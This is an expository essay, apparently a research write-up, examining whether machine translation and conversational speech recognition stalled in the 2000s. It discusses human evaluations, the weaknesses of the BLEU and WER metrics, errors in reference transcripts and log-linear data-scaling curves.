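In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) compared translations from the best WMT system from 2007 and the best from 2012 for seven language pairs. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate translations one at a time on a 100-point scale. Some workers rated fluency, meaning how far they agreed that the text was fluent English (or French, German or Spanish). Others rated adequacy, meaning how well the text expressed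 the meaning of a human reference translation. The raters did not see the original sentence, so they needed to know only one language.

To catch careless raters, the researchers put deliberately damaged translations in every batch of 100. For fluency ratings they moved two words to random places, and for adequacy ratings they deleted a run of words. They discarded raters who did not reliably score the damaged versions below the originals. That removed more than 40% of the raters and left about 140,000 ratings.

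The 2012 test might also have been harder than the 2007 one. To correct for this, Graham and colleagues had a single up-to-date system translate both, and added the difference in its ratings to the raw change:

$$\text{gain} = (\text{Best}_{2012} - \text{Best}_{2007}) + (\text{Current}_{2007} - \text{Current}_{2012})$$

For fluency, the average came to 4.5 + 5.9 = 10.4 points. For adequacy it was 2.0 + 8.3 = 10.3. The pairs differed widely:

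| Language pair | Fluency gain | Adequacy gain | BLEU gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | 22.1 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| English–Spanish | 12.4 | 11.8 | 15.7 |
| French–English | 10.3 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| German–English | 9.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| Spanish–English | 9.2 | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| English–French | 8.8 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| English–German | 0.0 | 2.9 | 7.5 |

The correction accounts for much of the gain in these figures, especially for adequacy, where it accounts for four-fifths of the average gain. On the 2012 test, the up-to-date system and the 2012 winners had nearly the same fluency ratings, 58.2 and 58.0. The ten-point gain in fluency therefore comes almost entirely from the 2007 test, where the up-to-date system scored 64.1 and the 2007 winners 53.5.

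That comparison is fair only if the up-to-date system had not already seen the 2007 test, which had been public for years. The Czech results give some reason to doubt this. The system's BLEU score for Czech–English fell from 52.3 on the 2007 test to 25.0 on the 2012 test, while its score for Spanish–English fell only from 51.2 to 38.3. Graham and colleagues suggest that harder texts cause more trouble for language pairs that are already difficult. But the same pattern would appear if the 2007 Czech articles and their translations were in the system's training data.

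The true average gain probably lies between the raw change and the corrected one. Even the raw change is enough to show that translation improved. Without the correction, Czech–English gained 9.7 points in fluency and 5.7 in adequacy, and English–Spanish gained 8.6 and 4.7. Spanish–English shows a gain only with the correction. Its raw fluency score did not change, and its raw adequacy score fell by 3.3 points. English–German is the only pair that gained little with or without the correction. Its raw fluency score rose by 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and its raw adequacy score did not change.

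### Edinburgh's English–German systems

WMT's BLEU scores have the same weakness as NIST's, because the test changed every year. The type of text alone could change scores a lot. In the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation's *Results* (2006), the best official English–German score was 18.2 on text similar to the training data and 11.0 on a different kind of text.

The University of Edinburgh's entries show how misleading the yearly scores can be. Koehn (2015), in *Machine Translation*, gives the BLEU scores of its phrase-based English–German systems as 20.1 in 2013, 20.1 in 2014 and 22.8 in 2015, apparently each on that year's own test. That looks like a breakthrough in 2015. But Sennrich scored the successive systems on the 2013 test alone, and on that test the 2015 phrase-based system was no better than its predecessor:

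| Edinburgh system, 2013 test | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |

The second row covers syntax-based systems, the statistical field's main attempt to get beyond phrases. These systems learn translation rules with slots from sentences that a program has parsed into grammatical units. One of Koehn's examples pairs the English "passing on" followed by two slots, as in "passing on to you some comments", with a German version that has the two slots first and the verb "aushändigen" at the end. A single rule can therefore move the verb past objects of any length, whereas a phrase-based system incurs a penalty for every word it jumps over.

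In 2013, human judges preferred Edinburgh's syntax-based English–German output to its phrase-based output in 55% of comparisons, although the syntax-based output scored 0.7 BLEU points lower. In 2014 the BLEU scores were equal, but judges again preferred the syntax-based output 55% of the time. For Czech–English and Russian–English, however, they chose it only 44% of the time.

The syntax-based system's best year was 2015, when it gained 1.8 points, but much of that gain came from neural networks. Koehn lists two neural components, a language model and a model that predicted each word from the words it is grammatically attached to, which together raised the system's score on the 2013 test from 20.0 to 21.0. Without that point, Edinburgh's best English–German system was only about 0.7 points better in 2015 than in 2013. Even this may overstate the improvement, since the 2013 test was public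 by then and the team could check its design choices against it.

Progress was probably faster before 2013. Sennrich also cites the English–German scores from Graham and colleagues' experiment, in which the best system of 2007 scored 14.6 on the 2007 test and the up-to-date one scored 23.6. That is a gain of about 1.3 points a year, compared with 0.6 a year for Edinburgh's best statistical system between 2013 and 2016, including its neural components. The two rates come from different tests, and the first may be too high if the old test was used to develop the newer system. In 2016 Edinburgh's fully neural system scored 24.7, beating the syntax-based one by 2.6 points, a larger gain than the statistical systems had made in three years.

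### Data or methods?

NIST's separate tracks for limited and unlimited training data offer a partial check on whether scores rose only because data grew. In 2005 the extra data made almost no difference to Google, which scored 51.3 in Arabic without it and 51.4 with it. In 2006 and 2008 it added between 1.8 and 2.5 points in each language. The gains on the progress test, including BBN's 7.7 points in Arabic, all came in the limited track.

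The gains in the limited track aren't strong evidence for better methods, because the permitted data could grow between rounds. In 2005 teams could use LDC material from before December 2004, and in 2006 they could use whatever was in LDC's public catalogue before February of that year. Some of the gains may have come from the additional data.

Comparisons within a single year are cleaner. Adding Koehn's neural components to an existing system raised scores by about a point, and judges preferred syntax-based German translations to phrase-based ones from the same laboratory. Those gains are much smaller than the ones from 2007 to 2012, so data may well have been the larger cause, though it was not the only one.

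### Was it a stall?

Translation systems clearly improved between late 2004 and 2011, so "stall" is the wrong word for the field as a whole. Arabic–English translation kept improving at the same pace until at least 2012, and raters saw large gains in Czech–English and English–Spanish. It is unclear how much speech recognizers improved on conversational speech between late 2004 and 2011.

"Slowdown" fairly describes Chinese–English after 2009. English–German comes closest to a real stall, because raters found little or no improvement over five years and BLEU then rose by well under a point a year. German–English improved much more, gaining 14.3 points in adequacy in Graham and colleagues' experiment and 3.3 even before the correction, so the difficulty seems to have been producing German sentences more than the difference between the two languages.

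The systems still had many mistakes to fix during each of these slowdowns. Koehn corrected 100 sentences from Edinburgh's 2015 syntax-based German–English system by hand and found an average of 2.85 errors per sentence. Only 16 sentences had none.

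## Did the scoring methods distort the picture?

WER and BLEU are both crude measures with documented faults. Most of these faults can't create a plateau, because they affect old and new systems alike. A plateau would be an illusion only if systems kept improving in ways the score didn't measure, or if they were already close to the best achievable score.

### What counts as a word error

WER gives every word the same weight, so writing "a" for "the" counts as much as getting a name wrong. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, listed the most common mistakes that a Microsoft recognizer and professional transcribers made on Hub5'00. Both mostly confused or dropped short words such as "a", "and", "is" and "it", which a reader would often not miss. But on the CallHome calls, the recognizer wrote an acknowledgment such as "uh-huh"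 45 times where the speaker had hesitated with "uh" or "um", a mistake the transcribers made only 5 times. Speakers use "uh" to keep their turn and "uh-huh" to invite the other person to go on, but WER counts the mistake as one ordinary substitution.

Transcripts with the same WER can also contain different kinds of error. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, analysed the same transcripts and found that people tended to leave words out, while the recognizer tended to replace them with wrong ones. On CallHome, the recognizer was 80% more likely than the transcribers to misrecognize a content word, such as a noun or a verb. A wrong noun can mislead a reader more than a missing "um", so the machine's transcript may have been less useful than a person's with the same WER.

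None of this explains the plateau. If recognizers had improved on important words after 2004, WER would still have fallen, unless they had also become worse on unimportant ones.

### Mistakes in the reference transcripts

The human transcripts used as the standard contain mistakes too. In *Resegmentation of SWITCHBOARD* (1998), Deshmukh, Ganapathiraju and colleagues described a project at Mississippi State University to correct the Switchboard transcripts by listening to the calls again. They estimated that about 10% of the words in the originals were wrong, and that their corrections cut this to about 2%. In *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019), Zayats, Tran and colleagues compared old and corrected transcripts over 1.3 million words and found a difference of only 5%. They ignored some differences in spelling convention, and the older transcripts they used already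 included some corrections.

Mistakes in test transcripts cause some correct output to be scored as wrong. The Mississippi State group found that correcting one set of test transcripts lowered the word error rate (WER) by more than two points. Mistakes in training transcripts also make the recognizer itself less accurate. When the group adapted an existing acoustic model to about 20 hours of speech with corrected transcripts, its WER fell from 49.8% to 47.9%.

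Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, did the same for the Switchboard half of Hub5'00. A linguist checked the reference transcripts against the audio, with transcripts from four human services to consult. Most of the changes undid the work of a conversion script that had split every contraction into two words, so that one misheard "I'm" could count as two errors. The researchers then rescored six recognizers, including the IBM system that held the record with a published 4.3%, and relaxed the scoring rules step by step:

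| Scoring method (each row adds a change) | IBM research system | Open-source baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and rules as distributed | 4.63% | 10.18% |
| NIST's later rules for matching variant forms | 4.39% | 9.92% |
| Corrected transcripts | 2.72% | 8.15% |
| Contractions accepted in either form | 2.63% | 8.07% |
| Hesitations and "uh-huh" words excluded from output | 2.37% | 6.48% |
| Each side of a call scored as one long segment | 2.30% | 6.43% |

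Changes to the scoring alone removed half of the record system's errors. Some of the later changes are debatable, because a recognizer that writes "uh-huh" in the wrong place has made a mistake. Correcting the transcripts was the least debatable change and made the most difference to the IBM system's score.

Corrected transcripts lowered WER by 1.7 to 2.4 points for all six recognizers, although their error rates ranged from about 4% to 12%. If the effect was about as large for the recognizers of the 2000s, it hardly changes the trend. Taking two points off Cambridge's results from 2000 and 2002, 19.3% and 16.4%, raises the relative reduction from 15% to 17%. The faulty transcripts therefore made progress look slightly slower than it was. The distortion grew as error rates fell, because two points are about a tenth of the errors at 19.3% but nearly half at 4.4%.

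Scoring faults are far too small to explain the stall after 2004. If errors had kept falling by about 20% every eighteen months, as they did under EARS, IBM's error rate of 15.2% in late 2004 would have dropped to about 5.4% by late 2011. The actual rate may have been 14%, though the date of that figure and the test it came from are both uncertain. Scoring faults would have to account for most of that gap of almost nine points for the plateau to be an illusion.

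NIST's tests made all the results look better because laboratories could use the reference transcript's division of each call into utterances, which nobody has when transcribing a new recording. In Faria and colleagues' tests, using the reference division lowered the WER of commercial recognizers by up to 1.3 points.

### How many errors do people make?

If careful listeners disagree about what a speaker said, no recognizer can score 0%. For years, the standard estimate of human error on Switchboard was 4%, from Lippmann (1997), *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, which also gives a 43% error rate for a good recognizer. Lippmann's source for the 4% was "A. Martin, 1996. Personal communication", and there was no published data behind it for anyone to examine. Lippmann reports that court reporters and temporary workers transcribed the calls, and that linguists and speech scientists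 then checked more than 14,000 of the words, replaying both sides of the conversation and voting on the difficult passages.

Microsoft's researchers measured human error themselves for *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). Each week a contractor transcribed dozens of hours of speech for the company, with a second listener correcting the first one's work. One week the researchers added the Hub5'00 calls to that week's work without comment. The transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong on the Switchboard half and 11.3% on CallHome. They worked from short clips of one side of a call, the same input the recognizer received, so they often lacked the context that a person would normally use.

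IBM doubted these figures and commissioned its own test. Saon and colleagues hired three transcribers with good records, told them which conventions to follow, and had a fourth check their work. The contractor knew about the experiment, and, according to Stolcke and Droppo, the transcribers could listen to whole conversations. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% and 6.8%. IBM chose that person by their score on this same test, so 5.1% is optimistic. But even the weakest of the three did much better on CallHome than Microsoft's transcribers. The difference was largely in omissions. Microsoft's transcribers left out the word "I" 73 times on CallHome, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber.

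LDC had approached the question differently, by having people transcribe the same calls independently. Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2010), in *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency*, found that careful methods produced more agreement than quick ones. Stolcke and Droppo give the figures for the RT-03 telephone calls, which are included here with the others:

| Transcribers | Switchboard or similar calls | CallHome |
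|---|---|---|
| Court reporters and temporary workers, 1996 | 4% | – |
| LDC, careful transcription (disagreement) | 4.1–4.5% | – |
| LDC, quick transcription (disagreement) | 9.6% | – |
| Microsoft's contractor, routine work | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's contractor, best of three | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's contractor, weakest of three | 5.6% | 7.8% |

According to Zayats and colleagues, 95% of the disagreements between LDC's careful transcribers were judgment calls, caused by contractions, fast or unclear speech, and stumbles. So there is a minimum error rate, but it depends on how hard people try and on the scoring. When Mansfield and colleagues rescored the Microsoft transcripts, they got human error rates of 7.0% and 14.0%. They could not reproduce the published rates because Microsoft had not described in detail how it cleaned up the text. The rates probably differed partly because Mansfield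 and colleagues counted a contraction as a single word.

Another suspected flaw in the test is that 36 of its 40 Switchboard speakers also appear in the training data. Microsoft's recognizer had an average WER of 5.9% on those 36 speakers and 7.5% on the other four. The four were probably just harder to understand, since the human transcribers, who had no advantage from familiar voices, had rates of 6.0% and 7.7%. With only four speakers outside the training data, the comparison can't rule out a small benefit to the recognizer from the overlap.

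Disagreement among human transcribers could have limited the scores of the recognizers of 2016 and 2017, whose error rates were below 6%. It wasn't what limited scores in 2004, when the best system still made about three times as many errors as a good transcriber.

### Linear and logarithmic charts

A simple calculation shows how much a linear axis flattens steady progress. Imagine two charts, each 100 millimetres tall. On a linear axis from 0% to 100%, every percentage point takes up one millimetre. On a logarithmic axis from 1% to 100%, like the one on NIST's history chart, every tenfold reduction takes up 50 millimetres. The table shows how far the line would drop on each for a series of results on Switchboard, using Cambridge's results for 2000 and 2002 and then the later figures that Saon and colleagues list:

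| Change in WER | Errors removed | Drop on linear chart | Drop on logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3% to 16.4% | 15% | 2.9 mm | 3.5 mm |
| 16.4% to 14% | 15% | 2.4 mm | 3.4 mm |
| 14% to 8.0% | 43% | 6.0 mm | 12.2 mm |
| 8.0% to 6.6% | 18% | 1.4 mm | 4.2 mm |
| 6.6% to 5.5% | 17% | 1.1 mm | 4.0 mm |

The line seems to level off after 8.0% on the linear chart, but on the logarithmic chart the last two drops are slightly larger than the one between 2000 and 2002.

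However, the plateau of the 2000s still appears on a logarithmic axis. The error rate fell from 19.3% to 16.4% in two years. The next fall, to 14%, removed about the same share of errors, but it took about nine years if the 14% figure dates from 2011, and the line would look nearly level on either a linear or a logarithmic chart. The axis can't explain Fortner's flat line either, because NIST's chart was already logarithmic.

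### What BLEU misses

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. The criticism came from within the field, since Koehn had helped develop phrase-based translation.

A machine translation can sometimes be scrambled without lowering its score. In one sentence from the 2005 NIST test, a system wrote that a prisoner "appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". The full output has 18 words, counting punctuation, and 10 of its two-word sequences occur in a reference translation. Cutting the sentence between every two neighboring words that don't form a matching pair leaves 18 − 10 = 8 blocks. Reordering the blocks preserves every match, so at least 8! = 40,320 orderings score as well as the original or better. One of them begins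 "which will he was, when taken appeared calm to the American plane". For some sentences in the test, the number of such orderings exceeded $10^{73}$.

BLEU also weights every word equally and gives no credit for synonyms missing from the references. In one translation, the words "when" and "taken" did not occur in any of the four references, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would leave the score unchanged.

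These examples prove only that BLEU could go wrong, because nobody builds a system that shuffles its output. Callison-Burch and colleagues also gave two cases in which it did go wrong. In the 2005 Arabic test, human judges ranked one entry first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. The entry was only partly automatic, because English speakers had chosen among alternative translations of each phrase and edited the result. In a sentence about an Iranian official's boycott of a conference and a king's accusation against Iran, the entry had "will not attend" where a reference translation had "would boycott", and "interfering" where the reference had "meddling". The judges gave this sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for both adequacy and fluency. The system that BLEU ranked second left out the boycott and got 3 and 2, although its sentence had slightly more matching word sequences, 72 against 70.

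With all seven entries, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings ($R^2$ = 0.14). Without the edited entry, it accounted for 87%. The other six were all phrase-based systems trained on the same parallel text, so BLEU ranked similar systems reasonably well.

Their other case was Systran, a commercial translator that used hand-written rules. The researchers trained a phrase-based system on the European Parliament's proceedings, using only 1/64 of the data so that its BLEU score would be just above Systran's. Three judges rated translations of 300 French sentences, and Systran did far better than expected from its BLEU score. The test sentences also came from the Parliament, so the statistical system had learned wording that would raise its BLEU score. That probably explains part of the discrepancy, but statistical systems had the same advantage in most tests.

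Joseph Olive, a program manager at DARPA, had reached a similar view. In slides from 2006, he called BLEU a "great tool for research in the 20-50 range" but said that it favored statistical systems and was not sensitive to comprehensibility or accuracy. On one slide, he showed samples from two systems that had scored 51 and 34 in the 2005 test and asked which was which. The answer isn't obvious, because one sample is clumsy throughout and the other reads better but lacks its main verb. Olive was arguing for a new measure for the GALE program, HTER, which counts the edits a person must make to correct a translation. By his range, BLEU was already losing its usefulness for Arabic news, where Google had scored 51.3 in 2005.

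### Did BLEU hide progress in translation?

Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tracking gradual changes to one system and for comparing similar systems, but they advised against using it to compare very different approaches. Most of the evidence for a slowdown comes from the kinds of comparison they accepted. BBN's successive Chinese–English entries and Edinburgh's successive phrase-based systems were each scored on a fixed test, so the small gains there are probably real.

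Human ratings also suggest that BLEU overstated progress in statistical translation. In Graham and colleagues' comparison of systems from 2007 and 2012, the language pairs ranked in nearly the same order of improvement by BLEU as by human ratings, but English–German gained 7.5 BLEU points with little or no gain in ratings. A line fitted to all seven pairs gives a rough estimate, from very little data, that BLEU would rise by about four or five points with no gain in ratings. One plausible reason is that developers tuned their systems to maximize BLEU, which could raise the score without improving the translations. Overstated progress would make the English–German plateau look less severe than it was.

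Small differences in score are less reliable. *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*, a newsletter article, describes studies since 2003 in which BLEU and human judges often ranked translations differently. Edinburgh's phrase-based and syntax-based English–German systems from 2013 are an example.

This unreliability may also have slowed progress by leading researchers to abandon useful ideas. Teams that tried to add syntax or to work out which sense of a word was meant had often failed to raise their BLEU scores, and Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested having human judges re-evaluate some of this work.

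BLEU's bias would most affect the comparison between statistical and neural systems. If BLEU favors statistical systems, as Olive thought, the 2.6-point lead of Edinburgh's neural English–German system in 2016 probably understates the real improvement.

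## How much did more training data help?

More training data kept helping in both fields through the 2000s. Each doubling brought roughly the same number of points, so every further gain of that size took as much new data as a laboratory had already collected. Researchers describe such returns as log-linear. If $D$ is the amount of training data, then

$$\text{score} = a + b\,\log_2 D$$

where $b$ is the number of points that each doubling adds to BLEU. For WER, $b$ is negative, because more data lowers the error rate.

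Other curves look much like the log-linear one at first. Under a power law the error rate is $cD^{-\beta}$, so each doubling of the data removes the same share of the remaining errors, and the gain in points shrinks. A saturating curve, $E + cD^{-\beta}$, levels off at a floor $E$. If the first doubling lowers a recognizer's WER from 20% to 18%, then after three doublings WER is 14.0% on the log-linear curve, 14.6% under the power law and 15.1% on a saturating curve with a floor of 10%. After ten doublings, the figures are 0%, 7.0% and 11.1%. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) fits a power law to neural translators, but researchers usually described the statistical systems of the 2000s with the log-linear rule.

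### A trillion words

Text in the target language was the cheapest data to collect, because a language model needs no translations. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, described language models that Google built from up to 1.8 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks). Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini (2012), in *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data*, wrote that BLEU rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, from billions to trillions. They also quoted rates from a 2005 tutorial on Arabic–English translation by Franz Och, one of the Google researchers. Each doubling of the language model's text added about 0.5 BLEU points, and each doubling of the translated text added about 2.5.

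At half a point per doubling, five more points take ten doublings, or $2^{10}$ = 1,024 times as much text. A laboratory that started with a billion words would need about a trillion, roughly the size of a collection Google took from public web pages. Another five points would take about a thousand trillion. At Och's rate for translated text, five points take only two doublings, or four times as much data, but people have to translate all of it first.

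Models this large needed a simpler way to handle word sequences that never occur in the training text. Conventional smoothing, which shifts some probability to them, has to keep the total equal to one. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), in a patent application with the same title as their paper, dropped that requirement. If a sequence occurs in the training text, its last word gets a score equal to its relative frequency, as in the simplest n-gram model. If it doesn't occur, the program removes the first word, scores the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a penalty, such as 0.4:

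$$S(w_i \mid w_{i-k+1}\dots w_{i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{f(w_{i-k+1}\dots w_i)}{f(w_{i-k+1}\dots w_{i-1})} & \text{if the sequence occurs} \\[2ex] 0.4 \times S(w_i \mid w_{i-k+2}\dots w_{i-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is a count. If the program gets down to a single word, the score is that word's count divided by the size of the training text.

Three toy texts from the application, "a rose foo", "is a rose bar" and "a rose is a rose", show how this works. They have 12 words in all. "Is" occurs twice, followed by "a" both times, so "a" after "is" scores 2/2 = 1. "Is rose" never occurs, so "rose" after "is" scores 0.4 × 4/12 = 0.13. These two scores add up to more than one, so they can't be probabilities, but this matters little for translation because the program only needs to compare candidates. In return, the calculation is easy to spread over many computers. Each computer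 stores the counts for sequences that start with the same two words, so it can calculate their relative frequencies without waiting for the others. The Google researchers named the method Stupid Backoff.

Web text was not always so useful. Miles Osborne of the University of Edinburgh built a five-word model from 144 billion tokens of web pages, after removing duplicates and spam. Osborne (2010) wrote in *Deviations in language models on the web*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, that it was "next-to-impossible to get anything useful" from such data for translation. Osborne guessed that word frequencies on the web differ too much from those in edited text, but gave no scores. By 2014, language models from a cleaned-up web crawl were adding 0.5 to 1.4 BLEU points in several languages, which is still a small gain from so much text.

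### Translated text

Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini ran the most systematic tests with translated text. Their French–English collection had 18.3 million sentence pairs from the websites of the Canadian government, the European Union, the United Nations and other international bodies. Their Chinese–English collection had 5 million pairs, all from the United Nations. They trained phrase-based systems on random samples of different sizes, then tested them on held-back text from the same collection and on text from other sources.

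| Training text | Test text | BLEU points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, United Nations | United Nations | 2.1 |
| Chinese–English, United Nations | Hong Kong legislature, news and a NIST test | 0.6 |
| French–English, official websites | Official websites | 1.5 |
| French–English, official websites | European Medicines Agency | 1.1 |
| French–English, official websites | News | 0.6 |

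Within each row, every doubling of the training data gave nearly the same gain, but the gain was 2.5 to 3.5 times as large when the test text came from the same collection as the training text. The exception was the medical documents, which came from a different collection but gained almost as much, probably because they have short, repetitive sentences and few unfamiliar words.

From these results, Turchi and colleagues argued that a moderate increase in data would usually help more than adjusting the model. They estimated that 10% more Chinese data would add 0.43 points, although at 2.1 points per doubling the gain would be only 0.29 (2.1 × log₂ 1.1). Their argument holds for larger increases. Adding 50% more data would gain 1.2 points, more than the neural components added to Edinburgh's English–German system in 2015. But if the new data does not match the text to be translated, the gain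 drops to about 0.35 points, and improving the model may be a better use of a researcher's time.

They also varied the data for the translation model and the language model separately, and found that doubling the translation model's data helped about 30% more than doubling the language model's. That ratio was similar on three French–English tests, but the separate rates are harder to believe. On the test from official websites, the rates were 1.8 points per doubling for the translation model and 1.3 for the language model, so doubling both should add about 3 points. The learning curve for the same test rose by only 1.5 points per doubling.

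*Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System* (Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini, 2008) reports the results of training 200 copies of Moses on samples of up to 1.26 million Spanish–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament. On the NIST metric, a variant of BLEU that gives more credit for rarer word sequences, the system scored about 7.5 on new sentences and about 11 on sentences from its training data. A human reference translation scored against itself got about 15. The system wasn't copying whole sentences, because its phrases had at most seven words and most test sentences had more than 20. So the phrase-based method could translate much better when it had already seen the right phrases. This comparison overstates what more data could achieve, though, because a new sentence would rarely consist entirely of familiar phrases in familiar combinations.

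Another experiment added random errors to every probability in the language and translation models. Errors as large as the probabilities lowered the score by no more than 10%. Extra data therefore seemed to help mainly by adding new phrases to the table, and only a little by making the probabilities of existing phrases more accurate.

Zipf's law explains why this kind of learning slows down. In any large body of text, a few words are very common and most are rare. A small collection already contains the common words and phrases, and new ones turn up less and less often as the collection grows. Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini concluded that neither more data of the same kind nor better ways of estimating probabilities were likely to help much. They recommended adding linguistic rules, or having the system request translations of the sentences it would learn most from. They also said that a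 radically different representation of language might change this. The abstract of a longer study, *Learning to Translate* (Turchi, 2012), repeated that the shape of the curve would probably not change without "major changes in the modeling and inference phases".

### How much speech would a recognizer need?

Few speech researchers had published error rates for different amounts of training data when Roger Moore, of the British company 20/20 Speech, looked for them. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, relied on two papers by Lori Lamel and colleagues from 2000 and 2002. In one series of results on broadcast news, WER fell from 26.4% with 8 hours of training speech to 21.0% with 140 hours. (An existing recognizer had produced the training transcripts, so they contained mistakes.)

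The gain per doubling can be calculated as in the BLEU example. Going from 8 to 140 hours is log₂(140/8) = 4.13 doublings, so each doubling removed 5.4/4.13 = 1.31 points. At that rate, halving the remaining 21.0% error rate would take another eight doublings, or about 37,000 hours of speech. Eliminating it would take 16 doublings, or about 9.6 million hours.

Moore extended the lines on a chart and got similar answers. The results from 2000 pointed to between 3 million and 10 million hours for an error rate near zero, and those from 2002 to between 600,000 and 800,000. Moore compared these totals with rough estimates of how much speech a person hears:

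| Age | Hours of speech heard |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | about 10,000 |
| 50 | about 100,000 |
| 80 | about 150,000 |

The recognizers would therefore need between 4 and 70 lifetimes of listening. Trained on the 10,000 hours of speech that a ten-year-old has heard, they would still get 10–20% of words wrong, whereas most ten-year-olds understand speech well. The estimates for adults are especially crude. Moore found no published data, so he assumed that people spend a quarter of the waking day in conversation, listening for half of it, and another 3.7 hours with the radio or television. But the conclusion would be the same even if the estimates were off by a factor of two or three. Children also learn without transcripts, though they can see what people are talking about. Moore concluded that more data alone would not be enough, and that the field needed methods that would get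 more out of each hour of speech.

Conversational telephone speech soon provided a larger test. In *Training LVCSR Systems on Thousands of Hours of Data*, Evermann, Chan and colleagues (2005) increased the training data for Cambridge's recognizer from 360 to 2,200 hours, or 2.6 doublings. IBM's results allow a rough estimate of how much such an increase helped. The best WER on the RT-03 test fell by 4.3 points between 2003 and 2004, and IBM's researchers judged that extra data had contributed about as much to their progress as new algorithms. If data accounted for half of the 4.3 points and had grown six- to tenfold, each doubling lowered WER by 0.65 to 0.8 points. That is only about half the rate in the broadcast series, although the two tasks are too different for a close comparison.

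### Testing the extrapolations

Moore's broadcast series covers about four doublings, and the forecast extends it by another sixteen. Over so short a range, quite different curves fit the data. These are the results of fitting three of them to the five error rates between 8 and 140 hours:

| Curve | Largest miss on the five results | WER at 10,000 hours | WER at 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
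| Log-linear | 0.15 points | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| Power law | 0.24 points | 15.1% | 8.7% |
| Power law with a floor of 10% | 0.33 points | 16.2% | 12.4% |

The log-linear curve fits best, but all three curves come within a third of a point of every result. Their predictions for 10,000 hours are similar, but at 10 million hours, one predicts almost perfect recognition and another predicts about one error in every eight words. The log-linear curve must eventually fail, because with enough data it predicts error rates below zero.

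The choice of data points can matter as much as the choice of curve. The 2002 series that used proper transcripts runs from 0.2 to 123 hours, and Moore described its results as nearly linear, but the gain from each doubling of the data shrank from 8.5 points at the start to 2.5, then 1.6, then 1.3. A line through the results for 1 and 123 hours reaches zero errors at about 35,000 hours, well within a human lifetime. A line through those for 33 and 123 hours reaches it at about 790,000, and one through those for 67 and 123 hours at about 2.5 million. Moore's target of zero errors was also stricter than human performance. By Moore's account, people made about a tenth as many errors as recognizers. Matching them in the broadcast series would mean an error rate of 2.1%, which would take about 3 million hours, compared with 9.6 million for zero errors.

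So the exact totals mean little, but the evidence supports Moore's main point. All three curves put the error rate at 13% or higher with as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that a version of Whisper, a much later neural recognizer, outperformed human listeners after training on data at the scale of the forecast, more than 500 years of nonstop speech (about 4.4 million hours). Whisper used a different method on a different task, so its result can't confirm a forecast about Gaussian systems.

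The translation results cover a wider range of data sizes, and there the log-linear rule overestimates the gains. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) reports scores for phrase-based English–Spanish systems trained on 0.4 million to 385.7 million words of parallel text, roughly doubling each time. The first five doublings raised BLEU from 16.4 to 23.5, a gain of 7.1 points. The next five raised it to 28.6, a gain of 5.1. If the gains had continued at the earlier rate, the final score would have been 30.6, two points higher. With a large language model added, the gains shrank faster, from 6.1 points in the first half to 2.5 in the second.

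Turchi and colleagues saw no such slowdown up to nearly 20 million sentence pairs. But their French–English samples covered only 4.3 doublings, and the larger samples overlapped, so their results were not independent. The log-linear rule is a good approximation over a few doublings but probably too optimistic over many.

### The right data

An extrapolation also depends on the new data being as relevant as the old. Turchi and colleagues calculated that their Chinese–English system would need close to 180 billion sentence pairs of United Nations text, or 36,000 times their whole collection, to translate the proceedings of the Hong Kong legislature as well as it translated United Nations documents after training on just 10,000 pairs. The Hong Kong text may be harder to translate, which would inflate that figure. Even so, a few thousand translated sentences from the legislature itself would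 almost certainly have been a better use of money than billions more from the United Nations.

The same limit applied to very large collections from the web. Turchi and colleagues cite 2010 experiments by Jakob Uszkoreit and colleagues, who started with French–English and Spanish–English collections about as large as the one from official websites, which had about 480 million words. Adding more than 4.8 billion words from a different domain improved news translation by less than two points. At 0.6 points per doubling, this elevenfold increase, or nearly 3.5 doublings, should have added about 2.1 points.

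Speech researchers also adjusted for this. *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* describes the Cambridge recognizer that won the 2000 evaluation. CallHome calls made up half of the test but only 17 of the recognizer's 265 hours of training speech, so the team gave those 17 hours triple weight.

### Why steady returns looked like a stall

Under the log-linear rule, progress per year depends on how quickly data doubles. At half a BLEU point per doubling, a laboratory that doubles its data every six months gains a point a year. If doubling takes four years, it gains an eighth of a point a year, which is hard to detect when the test changes every year. If the data grows by the same amount each year, every doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

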